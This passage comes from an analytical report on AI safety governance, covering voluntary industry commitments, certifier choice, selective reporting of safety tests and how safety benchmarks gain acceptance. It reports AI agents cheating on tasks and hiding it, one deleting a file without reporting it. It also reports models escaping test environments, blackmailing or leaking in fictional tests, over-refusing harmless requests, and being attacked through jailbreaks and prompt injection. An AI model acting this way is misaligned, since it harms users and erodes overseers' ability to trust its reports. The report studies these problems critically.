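People who liked the accord disagreed about what it was for. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions of AI governance unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing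 deserved so much faith after the hacking incidents. If the accord was a first step, its vagueness matters less than whether anyone tightens it. But it may have led to less oversight, even if every signatory complies, if it replaced the order that officials had considered in May.

### The first deadlines

In September the accord set no deadlines, so no signatory could miss one. In early October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the force had agreed with the six companies. It listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

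By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

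The deadlines are still an improvement. From January, journalists can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and where its roadmap is, and a company with no answer will have missed a date it agreed to. But most of the deadlines are for preparations. A company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit takes three years or the auditor sees very little. It also sets its own timeline for the technical controls, which are the part most likely to stop a model from hacking anyone. A company faces no penalty if it misses a date or if an auditor finds that its controls don't work.

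### Who signed, refused or signed in part

Companies had much less control over the EU Code. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller firms had signed. Signing committed many of the smaller firms to little, because the safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories then.

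Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed despite its concerns about copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it supported. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta and xAI are still bound by the AI Act itself.

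The Paris Call, which President Macron's government launched on 9 November 2026, is much looser, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that signed. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign, as Stanciuc noted at the time.

| Company | EU Code, 2025 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
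|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Microsoft | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Absent |

The burden of complying does not seem to fully explain which texts a company signs. The EU Code is the most demanding of the three, since it is detailed and backed by a regulator. Google and Microsoft both signed it, and each then stayed out of a text that required less. Meta signed the Joint Commitment but not the Paris Call, which is arguably looser. The burden could still explain more than these cases suggest, because the same clause can be harder for one company to meet than for another. xAI accepted the EU Code's safety chapter, which involves a lot of testing, and rejected its copyright chapter, which might have affected what data it could train on.

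Politics explains some of the absences. Google and Meta signed the text that Trump sponsored and stayed out of the French one, which his government hadn't joined. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the French text while dealing with the same president. Companies also have a commercial reason to sign the EU Code. Mistral, a French company with many European customers, gains more from good relations with European regulators than Meta does. Meta had long released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but Mistral releases them too and still signed, so open weights were not by themselves a reason to refuse.

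A principled objection explains Meta's record better than it explains the other companies'. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the executive order in May, after Meta had already refused a code that a regulator would oversee. He then drafted an accord in which a company answers to its own board. Meta seems to object less to safety procedures than to having a government judge them. The Paris Call fits this explanation less well, since nobody enforces it. Musk's record doesn't fit it either, because he also lobbied against the May order, yet xAI signed the EU Code's safety chapter. With five or six companies and three texts, almost any explanation will fit some of the cases, so none of this is strong evidence about motives.

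It is just as hard to tell whether these schemes suffer from adverse selection. Three of the six signatories of the Joint Commitment had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and they may have signed to repair their reputations. But a company that monitors its models carefully will also find and disclose more incidents than one that doesn't.

### Choosing a friendly certifier

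A company that can't write a standard may still be able to choose who judges its technology. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). The owner of a technology wants users to adopt it, but users don't know how good it is. The owner picks a certifier, which examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it. Certifiers differ in how much they weigh the owner's profit against users' interests, and a certifier friendlier to the owner will endorse worse technologies. Users know how friendly the certifier is and discount its endorsement accordingly. The owner therefore chooses the friendliest certifier whose endorsement will still persuade users.

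For example, suppose an AI product is equally likely to be worth −6, −5, −1, 1 or 4 to a customer. The average is −1.4, so nobody buys it without a certificate. If a certifier rejects only products worth −6, the ones it passes are worth −0.25 on average, and customers still won't buy. A stricter certifier that also rejects products worth −5 passes products worth 1.33 on average, so customers buy. The developer has no reason to choose anyone stricter. One in three certified products is then bad for its buyer, even though customers know exactly what the certificate means.

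A developer with a weaker reputation needs either a stricter certifier or a concession to customers, such as a lower price. If every value is lower by 2, the best three of the five products are worth −0.67 on average, so customers no longer trust a certificate that lets all three through. The developer can use a certifier that passes only the best two, or it can offer a concession worth 1, which raises the average of the best three to 0.33 and makes the friendlier certifier enough again. If every value is instead higher by 2, the average product is worth 0.6 and sells without a certificate.

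So in this model, a friendly certifier isn't a sign of a bad product, since the best-regarded companies can get by with the friendliest certifiers. Lerner and Tirole, with Benjamin Chiao, later studied real standard-setting organisations in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007). They found that organisations friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, for example on patent licensing, and tended to produce higher-quality standards. Both results match the model.

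In the model, users bear the consequences of a bad choice themselves, which makes it less reassuring for AI safety. A business choosing an AI system cares whether it works and keeps files private. If the system could also help a stranger make a biological weapon, the business bears almost none of that risk and has little reason to insist on a certifier that tests for it. Certifiers competing for credibility could then become strict about harm to customers but stay lenient about harm to everyone else. A regulator or another audience that cares about the wider harm could correct this, but only if it knows how strict the certifier is. Each signatory of the Joint Commitment hires its own external auditor, so the same incentive applies when it chooses one.

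### Who sits on a standards committee

Formal standards bodies address some of these problems by putting companies, public officials, researchers and consumer groups on the same committee and aiming for consensus. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC jointly run the main committee for AI, JTC 21. The European Commission asked the two organisations to write standards that companies can use to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These standards are still optional, but a company that follows them will find it easier to show that it obeys the law.

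In practice, companies supply most of the people who write standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The members included staff from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. One reason is that drafting takes many hours over several years, and the committee doesn't pay for them. A large company can make the work part of an employee's job, while a small charity may have to give up a campaign to attend.

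The count is a weaker measure of influence than it appears. National delegations cast the formal votes on European standards, so four employees of one company don't have four votes. Companies also disagree with one another. A bank that buys AI to assess loans may want stricter documentation than the company selling it, because the bank is accountable for the results. A consultancy that sells compliance services could profit from a more demanding standard.

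Most of a standard's content is settled before any vote, when someone proposes a definition and the rest of the working group objects or lets it stand. A company with staff at every meeting has more chances to propose and object than a consumer group that attends one meeting in five. To measure how attendance affects the text, researchers would need to follow individual clauses from draft to draft and see whose comments changed them. The committee's working documents mostly circulate among its participants, so outsiders can find out who attended more easily than who changed the text.

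## How developers choose which safety tests to report

Even a carefully drafted standard usually leaves the developer to decide which safety tests to run and which scores to publish. In the 2023 White House commitments, for example, companies promised to publish reports on their new models, but the text doesn't name any test that a report must include. Publishing no report may break that promise, but a developer could probably run ten tests and report only the three that went well without breaking it.

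In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an economic argument that this freedom shouldn't matter much. If sellers know more about their products than buyers do, and those with good products can prove it, buyers will suspect any seller that stays silent. Almost all sellers will therefore end up disclosing what they know.

### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose four developers have run the same safety test, and their models scored 90, 70, 50 and 30, where higher is better. Customers know the four scores but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model is worth the average, 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then know that a silent developer has either 50 or 30 and assume its model is worth 40, so the developer with 50 gains by publishing too. Only the developer with 30 stays silent,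 and customers can work out its score.

If customers' suspicion of silence already forced AI developers to publish their safety scores, a standard requiring publication would have almost no additional effect. But suspicion forces publication only if all developers use the same test and publishing puts very little burden on them. Customers must also be able to verify a published score, know that a silent developer has one, and think less of that developer for staying silent.

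### Where the argument fails for AI

AI developers publish test results showing what their models can do, but few publish results on how safely the models behave. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual AI survey, lists which benchmarks developers reported for seven models from 2025. Nine of the benchmarks measure capability, such as answering graduate-level science questions or fixing real software. Another nine, including HarmBench and a test of social bias called BBQ, measure what Stanford HAI calls responsible AI.

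| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Stanford HAI points out that the companies also run internal evaluations and red-teaming, which the table leaves out, so these counts don't show that developers neglect safety testing. A developer might publish fifty of its own safety tests and still have a count of zero in the table. But customers can't rank two models that were evaluated on different tests.

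Even two tests of the same fault can produce very different numbers. Stanford HAI describes one benchmark that measures how often a model makes things up when summarising a news article, and an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 5.3% of the time. Another asks 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law and health, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a hallucination rate of 82% on it. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales are not directly comparable. A developer could truthfully advertise only the first figure, and few customers would know that the choice of test made most of the difference.

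Customers also have trouble verifying the scores they do see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Most developers disclosed some evaluations, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the tests, which can inflate scores if the training data included the answers.

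A published score can also be wrong without the developer knowing. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% once the researchers removed passes that involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. An inflated score on a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but on a test where a high score means safe conduct, the same kind of error would make the model look safer than it is.

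Customers may also not know whether a company has a score at all. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt lets companies hide bad news. Suppose that, besides the four developers above, there are four more whose models would also score 90, 70, 50 and 30, but who never ran the test. Once the tested developers with 90 and 70 have published, six are silent. The four untested models average 60 and the two hidden scores average 40, so customers who can't tell them apart expect a silent developer's model to score about 53. The tested developer with 50 is now better off saying nothing, so neither it nor the one with 30 publishes.

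A standard could fix this by requiring each developer to list the tests it has run, even without the scores. Customers could then tell the two developers hiding a result from the four that had none, and the developer with 50 would again have to publish. But a developer expecting a bad score would have a reason not to run the test.

Some companies evidently don't expect to be penalized much for reporting nothing. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers about why they report some evaluations and not others. One said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". That only makes sense if readers think better of a company that reports no figure than of one that reports a bad figure, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires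 the opposite. Another interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Reporting seems better where customers have something at stake. Of the seven topics that Reuel and colleagues studied, developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. A business whose chatbot insults a customer is embarrassed immediately, and interviewees mentioned such reputational damage. By contrast, only about 8% of developers' release reports said anything about the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content. Poor conditions for these workers don't harm the businesses that buy the model, so buyers rarely ask about them.

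### Choosing the best of many results

A developer can give a false impression without falsifying any results, by publishing only the best ones. Suppose it puts a model through ten tests, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, regardless of the others. The model's true average is 50. Ten such scores divide the scale, on average, into eleven equal gaps, so the three best are about 91, 82 and 73. If the developer publishes only those three, readers see an average of about 82.

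Running more tests widens the gap between the reported average and the true one. With twenty tests, the best three average about 90, although the model is no better. Selective reporting can also make a worse model rank above a better one. If the worse model's scores fall between 0 and 80, its true average is 40. But its developer can run ten tests and report only the best three, which average about 65. A more honest rival, whose model has a true average of 50, runs three tests and publishes them all, so it reports 50 on average.

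Scores on real safety tests are correlated, since a model that refuses to explain how to make one poison will probably refuse to explain another. The stronger the correlation, the less a developer gains by choosing which scores to report. Readers can also correct for selection if they know how many tests the developer ran. An average of 82 would be impressive if the developer ran only three tests, but even the mediocre model in the example would average 82 on its best three of ten. System cards would therefore be much more informative if they stated how many tests the developer ran, including those with unpublished results.

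A developer can also choose among versions of a model. The best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity, not safety. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

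Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few large developers test many versions in private, publish the best score, and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Trying many versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development. The winner's lead will be partly real and partly luck, because the version that came first out of 27 probably also had a favourable run of votes. A developer could remove most of the luck by testing the winner again on new votes and publishing only the second score. The researchers also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

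Large developers also had an advantage in data, since each contest gave them a sample of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering people's questions, but the researchers attribute it largely to fitting patterns specific to the Arena.

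Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and also that Cohere submitted private versions as an experiment for the study. Their main recommendation, which doesn't favour any company, is that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

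The same trick would work on a safety benchmark that the developer runs itself. The developer could train twenty versions of a model, measure how often each one refuses harmful requests, and release the one that scored best on that test. Nobody outside the company would know about the other nineteen unless an employee disclosed them.

### Reporting since 2022

Reuel and colleagues measured what developers publish about a model's effects on society. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers. For each of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, they rated the amount of detail from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). A sentence such as "we check for bias" scored 1, and a benchmark score with little explanation scored 2.

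Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is real, but the comparison disadvantages developers. The researchers searched for outside studies by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a paper that ignored privacy was unlikely to turn up in the privacy search, while a developer's report that ignored privacy scored 0 for that topic. The scale also measures how much detail a report gives, so a detailed report of a badly designed test can still score well.

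Developers' reporting on environmental costs has become less detailed, with the average score falling from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The early figure covers only four models, so it could reflect which companies happened to release models that quarter. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared companies with their own earlier reports. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. The trend wasn't uniform, since average detail across all topics rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

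The average score in the 2025 Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety tests, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies. Still, six companies from the previous edition lost points, ranging from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Changes to the indicators also can't explain why AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, as it had in 2024.

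IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. So a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM wasn't competing to build the most capable models. IBM and the two companies ranked just below it, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before buying, which would make them the attentive audience that the disclosure argument depends on.

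Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that had signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. This is weak evidence that the code made companies more open, because the code was only months old and more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

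### A comparison the developers did not choose

Outsiders can avoid the selection problem by giving every model the same test and publishing all the results. The security company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, cheats on ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it.

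Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates for the four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how one of its models will behave. Customers couldn't have learned this by comparing system cards, because no two developers had run this test.

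Small differences between models may be due to chance. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it is hard to be sure that the model cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The ranking also depends on the danger being tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. OpenAI could accurately quote the cheating results, and Google the injection results. Coverage is uneven too, as in early December Gray Swan listed 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 8 for Gemini 4 Neon.

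Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it could have reasons to please the developer that came first. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and publishes the data for each model. But it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions suit one company's models.

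The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also detected cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate is consistent with Gray Swan's low figure for OpenAI's newer model, because the models and tasks were different. But it suggests that a low cheating rate on 25 scenarios doesn't show that a company's models rarely cheat in general.

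### Good and bad reasons for leaving a test out

Developers have legitimate reasons to omit tests. One is saturation, when nearly every model scores close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the hacking benchmark Cybench saturated and reported pass rates near 100%, so readers could judge the claim. Kouremetis objects that Anthropic published no audit for cheating alongside the scores, so some of those passes may not have been genuine.

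A developer that says it dropped a test because it was saturated should be able to give its last score and name the test's replacement, which should be a harder test of the same danger. Other companies' models should also score near the maximum. If their scores still range from 40 to 95, or if the developer's own score fell just before it dropped the test, concealment is a better explanation than saturation.

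Relevance is harder to judge. A test of image generation doesn't apply to a model that only produces text. Stanford HAI notes that a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may not suit one used for medical diagnosis, and a developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which its customers will build. But a test's relevance shouldn't depend on the model's score. A company that reported the test for its last three models, or that still reports it for a smaller model that does well on it, needs to explain why it left the test out for a new model.

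Some tests are also too difficult or expensive to run well. Reuel and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable methods for measuring privacy risks and the treatment of data workers, and one interviewee called designing new methods "incredibly time consuming". This excuse is more convincing for a topic that nobody has ever reported properly than for environmental costs, which several developers used to report in detail. It is also more convincing from a small non-profit than from a company that spends billions of dollars on training.

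The most serious reason for withholding a test result is that publishing it could help someone do harm. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack might be useful to an attacker. This risk justifies withholding the questions and answers, and sometimes the method, but seldom the overall result. Gray Swan publishes how often each model's safeguards against biological misuse fail under attack, 2.9% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, without publishing the attacks. Publishing even these figures carries some risk, because an attacker can use them to choose which model to try first. A developer that thinks the risk is too high can show the full result to a government tester and let the tester confirm publicly that the test took place and whether the model passed.

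Any of these reasons is more believable if the developer gives it before seeing the score. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance, partly because drug companies had been publishing successful trials and withholding the others. A developer could similarly publish its list of tests before a model finishes training, then report in the system card either a score for each test or the reason for leaving it out. A company could still fill the list with easy tests, but rivals and researchers could point that out before the results were in.

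## How a safety benchmark becomes accepted

Few safety benchmarks are used on leading models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues were trying to settle on a common set, and ran 24 prominent models through the same five benchmarks.

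### Who builds the tests

Academic researchers built many of the best-known benchmarks, but companies and non-profits build them too. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released DualChem. It tests whether a model helps with chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Sehwag (2026) describes it in *Introducing DualChem* as the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with a centre at NIST. Government experts helped decide what it should cover. A public benchmark also advertises the paid work of companies like Scale and Gray Swan.

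The non-profit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so it can only change what the others do.

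### Why researchers take up a benchmark

A researcher with a new method for making models refuse dangerous requests needs to show that it works, ideally without paying experts to read thousands of answers. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is convenient because a program can check for refusals by searching the answers for certain strings of text. This costs almost nothing, but it can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps anyway.

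The researcher also wants results that can be compared with those in earlier papers. If those papers used HarmBench, a result on a better but unknown test will be harder to publish. For researchers, a benchmark is therefore a bit like an interface standard, and a mediocre test can remain the most widely used if it gets an early lead.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of what drives adoption. They collected 31 benchmarks on hallucination, prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the available code, giving up if it still didn't work after four hours of setup and debugging. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, and 16% had flawless installation guides. Some contained successful jailbreak responses that anyone could download,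 but only 6% included any ethical guidance.

Chu and colleagues used citations as a measure of adoption. Benchmarks with prominent authors got more citations, as did those whose code ran immediately. Code quality, by standard measures, made no detectable difference. This suggests that researchers reward reputation and convenience. The code quality result doesn't show whether they also reward validity, because a benchmark can have tidy code and still be a poor test. Citations also reflect what researchers use, which may differ from what developers report in their system cards.

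Other audits assess the tests more directly. *BetterBench* (2024) rated 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from expert interviews and earlier research, found that widely used benchmarks differed in quality, and offered a checklist for improving them. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 210 safety benchmarks found recurring gaps between the behavior a test measured and the risk its makers said it covered. To find out whether developers prefer better tests, someone would have to compare ratings like these with the benchmarks developers report.

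### Tests that improve with capability

A company deciding whether to endorse a benchmark will think about how its next model will score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed that on many safety benchmarks the next model will probably do better even if the company does no safety work, because the scores rise with general capability. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
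2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they called it the capabilities score.
3. They scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if a safety test ranks five models in order of capability except that the third and fourth swap places, the correlation is 90%.

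| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
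| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS hardly measured anything separate from capability. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. The negative figure for WMDP means that more capable models knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

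Suppose a developer can endorse either TruthfulQA or WMDP. Its next, more capable model will probably score higher on TruthfulQA, and the company can present this as progress on safety. The model's safety score on WMDP will probably fall unless the company works to remove the dangerous knowledge. Endorsing TruthfulQA takes less work and looks better, but it changes almost nothing. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for when a company or researcher passes off capability gains as safety gains. Researchers also have an incentive to do this, because calling a project safety research can help them win a grant.

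The makers of a benchmark can't easily stop companies from presenting capability results as safety results. The bias test BBQ has one set of ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't say, and a second set where the text gives the answer. The second set is there for comparison and mostly measures reading comprehension, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with models' general capabilities. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the second set as a safety measure.

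A test that tracks capability can still measure something that matters. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together needs a true answer, whether it comes from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues reply that such a property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. That is reasonable advice for researchers, but a hospital choosing between two models this year still benefits from knowing which one repeats fewer falsehoods. The score becomes misleading only when the developer claims it as a result of safety work.

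The correlations might also arise because developers of capable models do more safety training. Ren and colleagues checked base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, and still found a correlation of 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation. But their models ranged from very small to very large, and the correlation could be much weaker among a few frontier models of similar ability.

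### What later studies changed

Work since 2024 has supported the warning but made the individual correlations look less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 71% using average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 16% using accuracy on safe records alone. The second figure had been 85% when they had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues' correlations, from 26 models, could also change if more models were tested.

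R-Judge also shows how a poor scoring rule can survive in a published benchmark. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this was higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

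Scores on tests of what models do, rather than what they know, still seem largely independent of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. In Wang and colleagues' study, more capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between capability and safety weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40.

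A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of 18 models tested, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, so some of that score may reflect tasks the model tried but couldn't do. It was also the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records in R-Judge.

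A safety benchmark can be easy to game even if its scores correlate only weakly with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. A single underlying trait explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three traits, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer could therefore raise its HarmBench score by making its model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

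One remedy is to score both kinds of request together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, giving refusals more weight. The company also plots each model's safety score against its general ability, so readers can see whether the two rise together. The launch version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgment. The narrow scope makes the index easier for companies to accept, but they could still disagree about the harms it leaves out.

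### AILuminate, a benchmark built by a consortium

MLCommons, a non-profit industry association known for its tests of computing speed, set out to build a safety benchmark that the whole industry would accept. It launched AILuminate in December 2024, after work by a group that included academics, civil society representatives and staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Anthropic and OpenAI as collaborators. Sponsors help pay for the work.

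The group that designed the benchmark was open to anyone and used consensus to make design decisions, such as which hazards to test. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), most participants were researchers and engineers, and there was no public comment period. As on formal standards committees, companies that could spare staff had more chances to shape the result.

AILuminate covers 12 hazards in three groups:

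- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction;
- non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy;
- hazards that depend on context: sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice without a disclaimer.

MLCommons hired outside suppliers to write 24,000 English prompts. Developers can use half of them as a practice set to find problems, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard, written as if by a naive user or by one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules. MLCommons also keeps the details of these judges secret, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter its model's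 answers and get a perfect score. As a result, outsiders can't fully check the judging.

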